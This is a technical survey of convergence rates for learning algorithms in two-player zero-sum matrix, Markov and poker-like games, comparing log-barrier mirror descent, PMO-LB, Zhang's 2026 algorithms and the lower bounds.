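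The argument is simplest for ordinary gradient descent with Ψ(z) = ½‖z‖², so that ∇Ψ(z) = z. Ignore the constraints on strategies for now, and assume that ‖z‖ never exceeds some number R and that the gradient estimates have a bounded mean square. Set

η_t = t^(-3/4) and τ_t = t^(-1/4),

so that η_tτ_t = 1/t. Write g_t for F(z_t) + τ_t z_t and ĝ_t for the players' noisy but unbiased estimate of it. The update is z_{t+1} = z_t − η_t ĝ_t.

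First keep τ_t fixed and look at the effect of the step. In a matrix game F is linear apart from a constant, so F(z) = Jz + c for some matrix J. The step changes the regularised gradient from g_t to g_t − η_t(J + τ_t)ĝ_t. Its expected squared length is

‖g_t‖² − 2η_t ⟨g_t, (J + τ_t)g_t⟩ + η_t² E‖(J + τ_t)ĝ_t‖².

Because the game is zero-sum, ⟨g_t, Jg_t⟩ = 0. The rotation that defeats plain gradient play drops out, and the middle term is just −2η_tτ_t‖g_t‖², or −(2/t)‖g_t‖². The last term is at most a constant times η_t², which is t^(-3/2). The expected square after the step is therefore at most

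(1 − 2/t) ‖g_t‖² + C t^(-3/2).

Now lower τ_t to τ_{t+1}. The difference is at most t^(-5/4)/4, so the gradient changes by a vector of length at most R t^(-5/4)/4. If G is its length before this change, its square rises by at most

(R/2) t^(-5/4) G + (R²/16) t^(-5/2).

The first term depends on G, which the proof has yet to bound. But since 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any a and b, this term is at most G²/t + (R²/16) t^(-3/2). The G²/t uses up half of the contraction from the step, and the rest has the same order as the noise. Altogether,

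E‖g_{t+1}‖² ≤ (1 − 1/t) E‖g_t‖² + C′ t^(-3/2).

Multiplying by t shows that (t − 1)E‖g_t‖² rises by at most C′t^(-1/2) per round. These increases add up to at most 2C′√t, so E‖g_{t+1}‖² is at most 2C′/√t. The root mean square of g_t is therefore of order t^(-1/4). F(z_t) differs from g_t by at most Rτ_t, so its root mean square is also of order t^(-1/4).

The same calculation explains the choice of exponents. The contraction per round must be at least of order 1/t for the effect of the starting point to vanish, so ητ ≥ 1/t. The noise builds up to a squared gradient of order η/τ, which should be no larger than τ², so η ≤ τ³. Together these give τ⁴ ≥ 1/t, so τ can fall no faster than t^(-1/4). The fall in τ also contributes a squared gradient of order τ², which is within the same limit. In the proofs based on divergence, the same schedule produced an error that did not shrink.

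### What the log-barrier repairs

The Euclidean argument assumes gradient estimates with a bounded mean square. Under bandit feedback this is false, because the variance of σ/x_i has no limit as x_i approaches zero. Fiegel and colleagues solve this problem with the log-barrier, Ψ(z) = −Σ ln z_j. Each player does the following in round t:

1. Draw an action i from the current strategy x, observe the loss σ and form the same estimates as in regularised EXP3.
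2. Subtract τ_t/x_j from the estimate for each action j.
3. Take a mirror descent step of size η_t with the log-barrier.

Written out, the new probabilities x′ satisfy

1/x′_j = (1 − η_tτ_t)/x_j + η_t · (estimated loss of j) + λ,

where λ makes them sum to 1. For the action that the player took, the estimate is σ/x_i, so the first two terms come to (1 − η_tτ_t + η_tσ)/x_i. One observation therefore changes a probability by a factor close to 1, however small the probability is. Take the player from the section on the first bandit rates who shows heads 1% of the time with η = 0.1. When heads loses, multiplicative weights cuts its probability to about one in two million. With the log-barrier (and leaving out τ_t), 1/x_i rises from 100 to 110, and the probability falls to 0.91%.

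The proof uses a matching measure of length. At a pair of strategies z, the squared length of a gradient f is Σ z_j² f_j², so a huge estimate for a rare action no longer makes the gradient long. If the column player's winnings of σ are counted as a loss of 1 − σ, the two players' estimates have a combined squared length of σ² + (1 − σ)², which never exceeds 1. The corresponding measure for entropy is Σ z_j f_j², which gives σ²/x_i for the row player. Its mean is at most the number of actions, but it can be arbitrarily large in a single round. The bound on the mean is enough to bound an expectation, as in regularised EXP3, but not to control every round with high probability.

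This measure changes whenever the strategies do, so the proof needs consecutive strategies to be similar in relative terms. Fiegel and colleagues show that for small enough steps, no probability more than doubles or falls by more than half in one round. Hait and colleagues rely on the same kind of stability and trace it to a 2018 paper by Wei and Luo.

To deal with the constraints, the proof ignores the part of the gradient that they block, as the tangent residual does for extragradient. Inside the simplex, this means subtracting the same number from the losses of all of a player's actions. Zhang writes the result out as

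g_j = z_j(F_j − b) − τ,

where each player has its own b, chosen so that Σ z_j g_j = 0 over that player's actions.

If the vector g has length at most τ, the duality gap is at most 2Kτ. Every g_j is then at least −τ, so no F_j is below b. A player's gain from switching to its best action is its current loss minus the smallest F_j, so the gain is at most Σ z_j(F_j − b). Over both players, these sums add up to Kτ plus the sum of all g_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the g_j is at most √K · τ, so the gap is at most (K + √K)τ ≤ 2Kτ.

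To turn the bound in expectation into a high-probability bound, the proof uses the fact that the noise shrinks with g. A random step changes ‖g‖² mainly through the step's inner product with g, so the change is of order η_t‖g‖. Let U_t be a rescaled version of ‖g‖². The quantity exp(√t · U_t)/t starts at or below 1 and does not increase on average as long as U_t has stayed below its intended bound. By Ville's inequality, such a non-negative quantity has probability at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, U_t is at most ln(t/δ)/√t in all rounds simultaneously.

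### The theorem and its conditions

The step size and regularisation in the full algorithm are

η_t = η(t + T₀)^(-3/4) and τ_t = τ · ln((t + T₀)/δ) · (t + T₀)^(-1/4).

Fiegel and colleagues prove that if both players run it with suitable parameters, then with probability at least 1 − δ the duality gap in every round t is at most

2Kτ · ln((t + T₀)/δ) · (t + T₀)^(-1/4).

"Suitable" means that η is small enough and ητ large enough, which forces τ to be large. The offset T₀ must also satisfy ητ ≤ T₀/ln⁴(T₀) and T₀ ≤ ln²(1/δ) · τ⁴. The thresholds for η and ητ depend on K and δ, and the paper does not compute them. Fiegel and colleagues expect the constants to be high in theory but conjecture that they would be reasonable in practice.

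The unknown τ matters because the time to reach a given gap grows at least like τ⁴. With two actions per player, δ = 0.01, a negligible T₀ and τ = 1, the bound falls below 1 after about 2 billion rounds. With τ = 10, it takes about 7 × 10^13 rounds, which is still far fewer than the roughly 10^22 rounds for the 2023 bound with a hidden constant of 1.

The players must also choose δ before they start, since it affects τ_t in every round, and the theorem holds only for that δ. The theorem does not limit the gap in runs where the bound fails, so it bounds the expected gap in round t only by the expression above plus δ.

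In October 2026, Zhang removed this input. Zhang's algorithm is for Markov games, which reduce to matrix games when there is one state and no weight on the future. The players again use mirror descent with a log-barrier, but they lower τ according to its current value instead of the round number. In the one-state case, they reduce τ by a fraction of order τ⁴ per round, so τ is of order t^(-1/4). This schedule does not depend on a horizon or a failure probability. The same algorithm satisfies a t^(-1/4) bound for every δ, with an explicit factor of K and additional logarithmic factors. The algorithm requires each player to know how many actions the opponent has.

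Zhang's proof combines the two ways of measuring progress. It considers an imaginary pair of players who take the same steps with exact payoffs, and uses the gradient to show that their gap is always small. It then bounds the divergence between this pair and the real one. The imaginary pair moves only a little in each round, so it is easier to follow than a regularised equilibrium.

Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether regularisers other than the log-barrier would work with a falling τ, perhaps without the high-probability guarantee. They also ask whether an optimistic version would be faster in practice, and whether a simpler proof could replace their long one.

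### Poker-like games, Markov games and other strategy sets

In an extensive-form game, such as poker, players make several decisions in a row without seeing everything. An information set groups the situations that a player cannot tell apart. Because a player's probabilities multiply along a path, the expected loss is linear in their products but not in the probabilities at individual information sets. For example, if a player bets with probability 0.5 and later calls a raise with probability 0.2, the product for that call is 0.1.

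Fiegel and colleagues apply the log-barrier algorithm to these products, known as sequence-form probabilities, which replace ordinary action probabilities in both the barrier and the loss estimates. If the players remember everything they have seen and done, the theorem gives the same bound as for matrix games, except that K is now the number of actions summed over all information sets of both players. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, K is 24. The main drawback is computation time, because each round passes through only a few information sets but the update changes the strategy at every information set, which takes time at least proportional to K. Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether players could update only the part of the tree they visit.

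For Markov games, Zhang improves the 2023 rate of t^(-1/(9+c)) to t^(-1/4), still assuming a limit on the expected travel time between any two states. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 10^4 rounds instead of more than 10^9. The problem is hard because the players' estimates of future payoffs define the game they are trying to solve in each state. If these estimates change quickly, the strategies cannot keep up, but if they change slowly, the estimates stay inaccurate for a long time. Zhang's players therefore keep two estimates per state. The first is a moving average that updates quickly and filters out noise. The second defines the game and follows the first in small, bounded steps, changing only after the players have visited every state since its last change. The players also lower τ more slowly when the two estimates disagree.

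The algorithm of Maiti and colleagues reaches t^(-1/4) with high probability in a different setting, where players choose points from arbitrary bounded convex sets and observe the exact payoff of the two points. It adapts A2L, the running-average reduction. In phase s, which lasts about s³ rounds, a player uses its running average in half the rounds and mixes in an exploratory strategy with weight 1/s² in the other half. The player then multiplies the difference in payoffs between the two halves by s² to estimate how good the exploratory strategy is. The opponent's exploration changes the payoffs by only about 1/s², so the noise has constant size after the multiplication.

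The s³ rounds then give estimates accurate to about s^(-3/2), whereas the earlier bandit version of A2L needed s⁴ rounds for the same accuracy. The first s phases take about s⁴/4 rounds and reduce the gap to about 1/s, which is the t^(-1/4) rate up to logarithms. The method would not work with payoffs from sampled actions, because the noise in a payoff of 0 or 1 does not shrink with the exploratory weight, and multiplying by s² would magnify it.

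## Faster rates when players observe more

The t^(-1/4) limit applies to players who see only their own payoffs, but in many applications players see more. Companies can look up a competitor's price, a defender may learn which target an attacker chose, and a self-play program can record both sides' moves. If both players see the actions that produced each payoff, their current strategies can converge at t^(-1/2), as fast as their average strategies do. But the obvious way to use this information still guarantees only t^(-1/4).

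### Estimating the whole matrix

Suppose that after each round both players observe the row i, the column j and the same noisy payoff with mean A_ij. Each can keep a table of average payoffs with one cell per pair of actions, compute the equilibrium of the estimated game and play it. The players also have to explore, for example by choosing a uniformly random action with probability α, because equilibrium strategies often give some actions zero probability and the estimates for those actions would otherwise never improve.

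This takes many rounds because the players explore independently. With d actions each, they play a cell that neither equilibrium strategy uses only when both explore and both pick the action for that cell, which has probability (α/d)². After t rounds they have about α²t/d² samples of that cell, so the error in its estimate is about d/(α√t). Exploring adds a gap of order α. The two errors are equal when α is √d·t^(-1/4), and Hait and colleagues prove this rate for the method. With ten actions each and 10^8 rounds, α is about 0.03, the rarest cells have about 1,000 samples, and both errors are about 0.03.

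Players who only need most rounds to be good could already explore better by using optimistic algorithms, which choose whatever could still turn out best given the data. According to Hait and colleagues, two papers from 2020 imply a random-iterate rate of t^(-1/2) for these algorithms when players see each other's actions. But an optimistic player sometimes picks an action just because it knows little about it, which prevents last-iterate convergence even for a single learner.

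### Why elimination fails

A single learner choosing among actions with noisy rewards can reach a rate of t^(-1/2) by elimination. It drops every action that is clearly not the best and explores the rest evenly. This is safe because trying an action reveals its own quality, so the learner soon identifies bad actions.

In a game, the quality of a pair of actions depends on what the players could gain by deviating, and they learn this only by playing other pairs. Hait and colleagues illustrate the problem with this game, where the entries are the row player's losses and ε is small, positive and unknown:

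| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

Action 1 beats action 2 and ties with action 3, while action 2 barely beats action 3. If both players choose action 1, they are at an equilibrium. If both choose action 3, the gap is 2ε, because either could gain ε by switching to action 2. To measure ε, one player has to play action 2 while the other plays action 3. That pair has a gap of 1 + ε, because the player using action 3 could gain that much by switching to action 1. An elimination rule would drop the pair after a few rounds, so the players would never learn ε.

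Keeping the pair is no better, because the players need on the order of t samples to detect an ε of about t^(-1/2), so they would have to play a terrible pair in a constant share of all rounds. According to Hait and colleagues, Saha and Krishnamurthy (2022) used the same game to show that an algorithm that estimates every pair's gap this accurately cannot have regret of order √t.

The example doesn't rule out fast convergence, though. The players can settle on action 1 without knowing ε, because a few rounds are enough to see that action 2 loses badly to it. They only need to judge the strategies they will play, rather than every pair of strategies.

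### Solving a regularised game in each epoch

The algorithm of Hait and colleagues, PMO-LB, takes advantage of this. It divides play into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each player keeps one strategy for a whole epoch and then does the following:

1. Average the payoffs of each pair of actions in that epoch to get an estimated matrix Â.
2. Add log-barriers to the estimated game, so that the row player's loss becomes xᵀÂy + γ Σ ln(1/x_i) − γ Σ ln(1/y_j).
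3. Play the equilibrium of this game, which is unique, throughout the next epoch.

The players update only about 20 times in a million rounds. The strength γ falls like d/√t, up to logarithms.

At the regularised equilibrium, the row player's estimated gain from switching to action i is dγ − γ/x_i, so an action that looks worse than current play by Δ has probability γ/(Δ + dγ). With ten actions and γ = 0.001, this probability is 1% for Δ = 0.09 and 0.1% for Δ = 0.99.

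The players' loss estimates are least accurate for rarely played actions, but these actions also have the largest safety margins. Ignoring d, the error in action i's estimated loss is about 1/√(x_i t), while the margin is γ/x_i, which grows faster than the error as x_i falls. With u = 1/√x_i, the error minus the margin is u/√t − γu², which is at most 1/(4γt) for any u. If γ is of order 1/√t, the gain missed because of estimation error is therefore at most of order 1/√t for every action, however rarely the players have tried it.

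The error in this comparison depends on how often the players used an action in the previous epoch, while the margin depends on the action's current probability. If that probability could jump from one in a million to one in ten between epochs, the action's estimate would be almost useless and its margin small. Hait and colleagues devote most of their technical work to ruling out such jumps. They prove that, with high probability, no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 16d from one epoch to the next.

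To show this, they assign u + 1/u − 2 to each action whose probability changes by a factor of u, and bound the sum over both players' actions by 7d. Part of each player's change is a reaction to the opponent's change, and in a zero-sum game these reactions cancel when added, as the rotation drops out of the proof for log-barrier mirror descent. The rest comes from the decrease in γ, which is at most a factor of √2 per epoch, and from differences between successive estimates of the matrix. These differences are small enough if earlier epochs were stable, so the proof is by induction.

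With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every round t is then of order

d² √(ln(d ln t / δ) / t).

The constants in the proof are large. When each player has two actions and δ = 0.01, the proof guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only after about 2 billion rounds.

### A test on security games

Hait and colleagues ran their experiments on *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that builds realistic security games from open-access data. Its creators argue that random matrices, a common alternative, tend to be degenerate test cases. In both games, a mobile defender protects targets on a 7 × 7 grid against stationary attackers. One game has five attackers and a 61 × 21 matrix, and the other has four attackers and a 39 × 35 matrix.

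PMO-LB and five other algorithms played each game for 10 million rounds, with ten runs per game. Four of the others ignore the opponent's actions: the 2023 mirror descent algorithm, the bandit version of A2L, the algorithm that explores using a shared seed, and the 2026 log-barrier algorithm. The fifth plays the estimated equilibrium with uniform exploration. PMO-LB consistently had the smallest gap. For most algorithms, the slope of the gap from round 10,000 onwards was close to the theoretical exponent.

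The comparison with uniform exploration is the fairest, since both methods use the same observations. PMO-LB was ahead within 10 million rounds, much sooner than the bounds suggest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound of d²/√t falls below the √d·t^(-1/4) bound for uniform exploration only after d⁶ rounds. If d is the larger dimension of the matrix, that is about 3.5 billion rounds for one game and 50 billion for the other. The factor of d² is therefore probably much too large, as Hait and colleagues suspect.

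### The best dependence on the number of actions

In September 2026, Zhang improved the bound's dependence on d from d² to √d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap under Zhang's algorithm is at most of order √(d/t) · ln^(3/2)(dt/δ) in every round t.

As in A2L, the players play averages of internal strategies, so each must work out its payoffs against the opponent's internal strategy. The bandit version of A2L needs long epochs for this, but players who see each other's actions can reweight a single observation. Suppose the column player chooses column 1 with probability 0.5, but its internal strategy would do so with probability 0.9. The row player multiplies payoffs from column 1 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and payoffs from column 2 by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. On average, this gives the payoff against the internal strategy. The row player knows both probabilities because it can work out the opponent's strategies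 from their common record of play.

These ratios become very large when an internal strategy gives substantial probability to an action the player rarely uses. Zhang's first remedy is adaptive averaging, which gives such rounds less weight. The weight of a round is d divided by the sum of the ratios for all actions of both players, capped at 1. If both players' internal and actual strategies agree, the sum is 2d and the weight is 1/2. With two actions, if the row player uses row 2 with probability 0.01 when its internal strategy assigns it 0.5, the weight drops to about 0.04.

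The other remedy is a correction to multiplicative weights that lowers the internal probability of actions with large ratios. The correction adds a negative term to the regret bound that grows with the mismatch between internal and actual strategies. The noise in the estimates grows with the same mismatch, but the adaptive weights limit the noise to a single factor of d, so the negative term can offset it.

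Each phase of the algorithm starts from a pair of strategies with a gap of at most e and, with high probability, ends with a gap of at most e/2. The starting pair keeps a fixed weight in the average, so play stays close to it until the internal strategies improve on it, and the gap never rises above 5e/4. Rounds with tiny weights can't continue for long, because each one raises the actual probability of the neglected action and so reduces its ratio. A phase therefore takes about d/e² rounds, up to logarithms, which gives the √(d/t) rate. The constants are again large, and with two actions and δ = 0.01, the first phase lasts at least 7 million rounds.

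No algorithm can improve on √(d/t) by more than constants and logarithms. In a game whose columns are all identical, the column player's choice doesn't affect the payoff, so seeing it doesn't help, and the row player is a single learner with d noisy actions. If one action is better than the others by ε, the learner may have to try each of them about 1/ε² times, or d/ε² in total. Finding a mixed strategy with a gap of ε takes about as many rounds, because sampling from it has a 90% chance of giving an action within 10ε of the best.

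With ten actions per player, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds compare as follows:

| Method | Bound on the gap | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated equilibrium with uniform exploration | √d·t^(-1/4) | 10^6 | 10^10 |
| PMO-LB | d²·t^(-1/2) | 10^6 | 10^8 |
| Zhang | √d·t^(-1/2) | 10^3 | 10^5 |

Zhang's algorithm also needs less computation and memory than PMO-LB. Each round takes time and memory proportional to d, whereas PMO-LB stores a d × d table and solves a game after every epoch.

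### Are these players still uncoupled?

Neither PMO-LB nor Zhang's algorithm needs messages or shared random numbers. Hait and colleagues say that whether this makes the players uncoupled depends on the definition. The definition that Fiegel and colleagues use for their lower bound forbids observing the opponent's actions. Neither algorithm is strongly uncoupled in the sense of Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, because both need to know how many actions the opponent has. PMO-LB also exceeds that definition's storage limit.

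The two algorithms differ in how much each player relies on the other. In PMO-LB, the estimated payoffs stay unbiased whatever the opponent does, because the mean payoff of a pair of actions doesn't depend on why the players chose it. Convergence still requires both players to follow the algorithm. A player using Zhang's algorithm also simulates the opponent's strategies, so if the opponent follows some other rule, ratios like the 1.8 above are wrong and the estimates become biased. Both proofs assume that the two players see the same noisy payoff.

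These assumptions are harmless if one program controls both sides, as in self-play, or in preference learning, where a system picks two responses and a person compares them. They are much stronger for two companies that can see each other's prices but not each other's profits.

### Exact payoffs of mixed strategies

Players can also benefit from observing a more precise payoff, even if they never see each other's actions. Suppose each player observes xᵀAy, the exact expected payoff of their two strategies. This is rather artificial in a matrix game, where players draw single actions, but more natural when a strategy is itself a point in a convex set, such as a way of dividing resources. The t^(-1/4) algorithm of Maiti and colleagues from the previous section works for all closed, bounded convex sets, and it runs in polynomial time if the players can efficiently maximise linear functions over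 them.

To estimate the payoff of a test point, the players give it a small weight in some rounds and magnify the resulting change in payoff. In phase 10, the weight is 0.01, so they multiply the change by 100. If they saw only a sampled payoff of 0 or 1, noise of about 0.5 would become an error of about 50, and they would need thousands of times as many rounds for the same accuracy.

In a set of dimension n, the player uses n test points, spread out so that their payoffs determine the payoff of every other point without magnifying errors too much. The regulariser also has to suit the shape of the set, so Maiti and colleagues fit an ellipsoid to the set and use the squared distance it defines. If the opponent's set has dimension m, the final bound is of order (n³ + m³)t^(-1/4), up to logarithmic factors, and holds with high probability. Dong and colleagues had proved a slower rate, t^(-1/6),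 and only in expectation. The phase lengths depend on δ but not on n or m, so the players don't need to know the dimension of each other's sets.

The lower bound for 2×2 games has the same exponent, but it does not apply here because it relies on noisy payoffs. The only noise in this setting comes from the opponent's exploration, so a lower bound would need a different argument.

### Games with a pure equilibrium

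Some games allow a t^(-1/2) rate even if players see only their own noisy payoffs. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves this for games with a unique equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. Both players use Tsallis-INF, an existing follow-the-regularised-leader bandit algorithm with the regulariser −2 Σ √x_i.

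Let Δ_i be the amount by which row i loses more than the equilibrium row against the opponent's equilibrium column, and let ω be the sum of 1/Δ_i over all the other rows. Define ω′ in the same way for the column player. The expected square root of the gap in round t is then of order

(ω + ω′) ln t / √t.

Ito and colleagues consider the sum of the players' combined regret relative to their equilibrium strategies and √T times a measure of their current distance from equilibrium. They first show that this sum is at most of order (ω + ω′) ln T. The combined regret cannot be negative, because the equilibrium row does at least as well as the value of the game against any column, and the equilibrium column does likewise against any row. The distance term therefore satisfies the same bound, and dividing by √T gives the rate.

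In the hard 2×2 games, the row player learns very little once its opponent is close to equilibrium. In a game with a unique pure equilibrium, it can still learn which of its actions is best. As the opponent settles on its equilibrium action, the difference in expected loss between a worse action i and the row player's equilibrium action approaches Δ_i > 0. After t rounds, the total loss of action i is larger by about Δ_i t, which eventually exceeds random fluctuations of order √t. Tsallis-INF can therefore converge in these games, even though its optimal regret against arbitrary opponents makes players react to noise at a mixed equilibrium.

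The rate is not uniform, because ω and ω′ can be arbitrarily large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if both players have two actions and a difference of 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 40,000 rounds. If the difference is 0.001 for both, this takes about 400 million rounds.

Ito and colleagues' bound on the square root of the gap guarantees only a 1/√t rate for the expected gap. The expected gap would fall like 1/t if the gap always stayed near its typical size, but the bound also allows a gap of 1 with probability 1/√t, which makes the expected gap 1/√t.

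## Where the upper and lower bounds still differ

The log-barrier algorithm of Fiegel and colleagues matches the t^(-1/4) lower bound up to logarithmic factors for guarantees that hold with high probability over all rounds at once. This settles a question that *The Harder Path* left open. The bounds on the expected gap and the dependence on the number of actions are less settled, and it is debatable which algorithms the lower bound should cover.

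### The expected gap

The lower bound for the expected gap is t^(-1/3), and players who share a random seed can reach it. Without a shared seed, the best rate that follows from a published theorem is t^(-1/4).

The log-barrier theorem does not prove this, because the players fix the failure probability δ in advance, and runs in which the bound fails can add as much as δ to the expected gap in every round. If the players know the horizon T, they can set δ = T^(-1/4), but that helps only in round T.

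Zhang's October 2026 algorithm does not take δ as an input, so the analysis can use a different value for each round. With δ = 1/t, the runs in which the bound fails add at most 1/t to the expected gap in round t. For matrix games, δ enters the bound only through the factor

[ln(8(t+2)²/δ)]^(7/8).

In round 1,000,000, replacing δ = 0.01 with δ = 1/t raises this factor by about 23%. The expected gap is therefore of order t^(-1/4), up to logarithms, in every round. Zhang does not state this consequence. The best earlier anytime rate for the expected gap without a seed was t^(-1/6), from 2023.

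This still leaves a large difference. Ignoring constants, an expected gap of 0.01 takes 10^8 rounds at t^(-1/4) and 10^6 at t^(-1/3).

A sharper analysis of the same algorithm probably won't make the bounds match, because a good bound on the expected gap conflicts with a good high-probability bound. In the hard 2×2 games, the row player has to learn a small number ε. It gets information about ε only when the column player deviates from an even mixture, and the amount is proportional to the square of the deviation. Suppose these deviations stay below t^(-1/4) in every round with high probability, and their mean is below t^(-1/3). Their mean square is then at most about t^(-7/12), so over T rounds the squares add up to about T^(5/12). The row player can detect ε only if it is above about T^(-5/24), and for smaller ε, its gap may be of that order. Since T^(-5/24) is larger than T^(-1/4), at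 least one of the two guarantees must fail.

After a million rounds, for example, deviations of at most 0.03 with a mean of 0.01 give a sum of squares of about 300, so the smallest detectable ε is about 0.06.

In general, if the high-probability exponent is a and the exponent of the expected gap is b, the same reasoning requires

a + 3b ≤ 1.

If a = 1/4, b can be at most 1/4, and reaching b = 1/3 requires a = 0, so the seeded algorithm's occasional very bad rounds are unavoidable at that rate. This trade-off is a heuristic extension of the published lower bound and needs the same assumptions about what the players observe.

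### Reading a seed from the payoffs

Fiegel and colleagues say that players who share a seed are not uncoupled in the usual sense. However, in their model both players observe the same random loss, so they could probably generate a shared seed from it. The following construction is a sketch, not a published result.

Both players start by playing uniformly at random and compare the losses in rounds 1 and 2, then in rounds 3 and 4, and so on. For each pair, they write down a 1 if the first loss is larger, a 0 if it is smaller, and nothing if the losses are equal. The two losses in a pair have the same distribution, so 0 and 1 are equally likely in any game. Since the players see the same losses, they write down the same bits and know when they have enough. In matching pennies, half of the pairs produce a bit, so 40 bits take about 160 rounds.

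The seeded algorithm uses its random number to decide when to explore. With forty bits, the probability of exploring is accurate to within 2^(-40), which is enough for about 10^36 rounds.

When the losses rarely vary, the players take much longer to collect the bits, but uniform play already has a small gap. Let q be the probability that a loss differs from the most common value. A pair of rounds produces a bit with probability at least q, so 40 bits take at most about 80/q rounds. Each pair of actions is played with probability 1/d², so its mean loss is within d²q of the most common value, and the gap is at most 2d²q. If the players are still collecting bits in round t, q is probably no more than about 80/t. Their gap is then of order d²/t, which is well below t^(-1/3) for large t.

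If this is right, players can achieve an expected gap of order t^(-1/3) without a seed given in advance. The construction fails if each player sees the payoff with independent noise, as two companies might when they estimate the effect of a price change.

Zhang rules out a shared seed but lets the players coordinate through their payoffs. In the October algorithm, both players compute the same running average of past payoffs and use it to decide how quickly to reduce the regularisation. Their calculations stay synchronised only because they start together and see the same payoffs.

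### Norms above p = 2

Fiegel and colleagues conjectured that the exponent in their t^(-1/4) lower bound cannot be improved for the L^p norm of the gap with any finite p above 2. Zhang's October theorem implies this conjecture. If the failure probability δ is set to t^(-p/4), failures contribute at most t^(-1/4) to the L^p norm, and the rest of the bound is of the same order, up to logarithms. The logarithmic factor grows roughly like p^(7/8).

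The exponents are now:

| Norm of the gap | Lower bound | Without a seed | With a seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (expected gap) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| p = 3/2 | 2/7 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| p = 2 (root mean square) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Any finite p above 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For p = ∞, the bound must hold with certainty, and no convergence is possible. In the hard 2×2 games, every loss has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so any record of play that can occur with ε = 1/12 can also occur with ε = −1/12. No strategy is good in both games, so in at least one of them a gap of 1/24 or more remains possible in every round.

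### The number of actions

Zhang's bound of order d²t^(-1/4) for the log-barrier algorithm, with d actions per player, comes from an appendix to the September 2026 paper on observed actions. The theorem's bound on the gap is proportional to Kτ, where K = 2d is the total number of actions and τ sets the strength of the regularisation. The bound is quadratic in d because τ must also grow in proportion to K for the algorithm to keep up as the regularisation weakens.

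The constants in this calculation are enormous. The proof works with M = 1,024, which makes τ about 700 million when each player has two actions and δ = 0.01. The bound then falls below 1 only after about 10^47 rounds. Zhang was looking for the power of d, so a more careful choice of parameters could make these numbers much smaller.

The bandit version of A2L has a slower rate in t, d^(1/5)t^(-1/5), but depends much less on d. The log-barrier bound is smaller only when

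t > d^36.

With two actions per player, the two bounds cross after about 7 × 10^10 rounds. With ten, they cross after 10^36 rounds, when both equal 10^(-7), so the older algorithm has the better guarantee for any realistic game with ten actions.

The main theorem for Zhang's October algorithm covers Markov games and gives a bound with a factor of K, but a sharper bound in the appendix reduces this factor to K^(7/8) for matrix games. The gap is of order Kτ, and τ takes about K^(-1/2)τ^(-4) rounds to fall to a given value, so reducing the gap to g takes about K^(7/2)/g^4 rounds. The matrix-game bound is smaller than A2L's once t exceeds d^13.5, which is about 12,000 rounds for two actions and 3 × 10^13 for ten.

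For ten actions per player, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound | Type of guarantee | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent (2023), √d·t^(-1/8) | High probability | 10^12 | 10^20 |
| A2L, d^(1/5)·t^(-1/5) | High probability | 10^6 | 10^11 |
| Log-barrier, d²·t^(-1/4) | High probability | 10^12 | 10^16 |
| Zhang (October), d^(7/8)·t^(-1/4) | High probability | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^11 |
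| Regularised EXP3, (d/t)^(1/4) | Root mean square in one known round | 10^5 | 10^9 |
| Lower bound, t^(-1/4) | High probability | 10^4 | 10^8 |

The lower bound comes from games with two actions per player, so it does not show how the gap must grow with d. The √(d/t) lower bound for a single learner with d noisy actions also applies, but it is larger only while t is below d², which is the first 100 rounds for ten actions. After that, the best high-probability upper bound exceeds the two-action bound by a factor of d^(7/8), about 7 for ten actions and 400 for a thousand.

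The result for regularised EXP3 suggests that much of this factor comes from the proofs. Its bound has a factor of only d^(1/4), although it applies to the root mean square of the gap in a single round instead of the gap in all rounds. The theorem about the seeded algorithm bounds the expected gap with a factor of √K. If the players explored with probability (K/t)^(1/3) instead of t^(-1/3), the same proof would give a bound of order (K/t)^(1/3).

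Fiegel and colleagues consider the question most important for extensive-form games such as poker, where K can be very large.

### Signalling through play

All these comparisons assume that the lower bound's conditions hold. Fiegel and colleagues call an algorithm uncoupled if it controls the two players independently, without active communication. They acknowledge that this definition is informal, since a player could pass bits of information to its opponent through its choice of strategies.

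In the hard 2×2 games, the row player could estimate ε quickly if it knew which columns its opponent had chosen. The column player could signal its choices through the probabilities it uses in later rounds. For example, it could play column 1 for a while with probability 1/2 + s after choosing column 1, and with probability 1/2 − s after choosing column 2. The expected losses of the two rows then differ by about 2s/3, and the sign of the difference reveals the column. The row player needs on the order of 1/s² rounds to detect the sign, and shifting the probability by s adds about s/3 to the gap in each of those rounds.

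Sending actions one by one with s = t^(-1/4) takes about √t rounds per action, so the row player learns roughly √t of its opponent's actions. From these it can estimate ε to within about t^(-1/4), which is no better than without the code. After a million rounds, it would know roughly 1,000 actions and have an error of about 0.03.

A summary is far more efficient. If the row player uses row 1 too often, the column player wins more with column 1 than with column 2, and the difference is twice the gap the mistake causes. The column player can see this in its own results because it could profit from the mistake. By mixing evenly between the columns for t rounds, it can measure the difference to within about 1/√t. It then needs only a few bits to tell the row player which way to adjust and by how much.

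With a tilt of 0.01, the column player needs about 200,000 rounds to send one bit, with an error rate of about 0.1%. Sending the bit causes a gap of 0.003 during those rounds. As t grows, the tilt and the row player's mistake can both shrink like t^(-1/2), up to logarithmic factors. The players would therefore converge at a rate of about t^(-1/2) on these games, even though each sees only its own actions and payoffs.

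This is also a sketch, and it does not provide a t^(-1/2) algorithm for all matrix games. Players who don't know the game would first have to find out which tilts their opponent can notice. But it shows that the lower bound depends on more than the players not seeing each other's actions.

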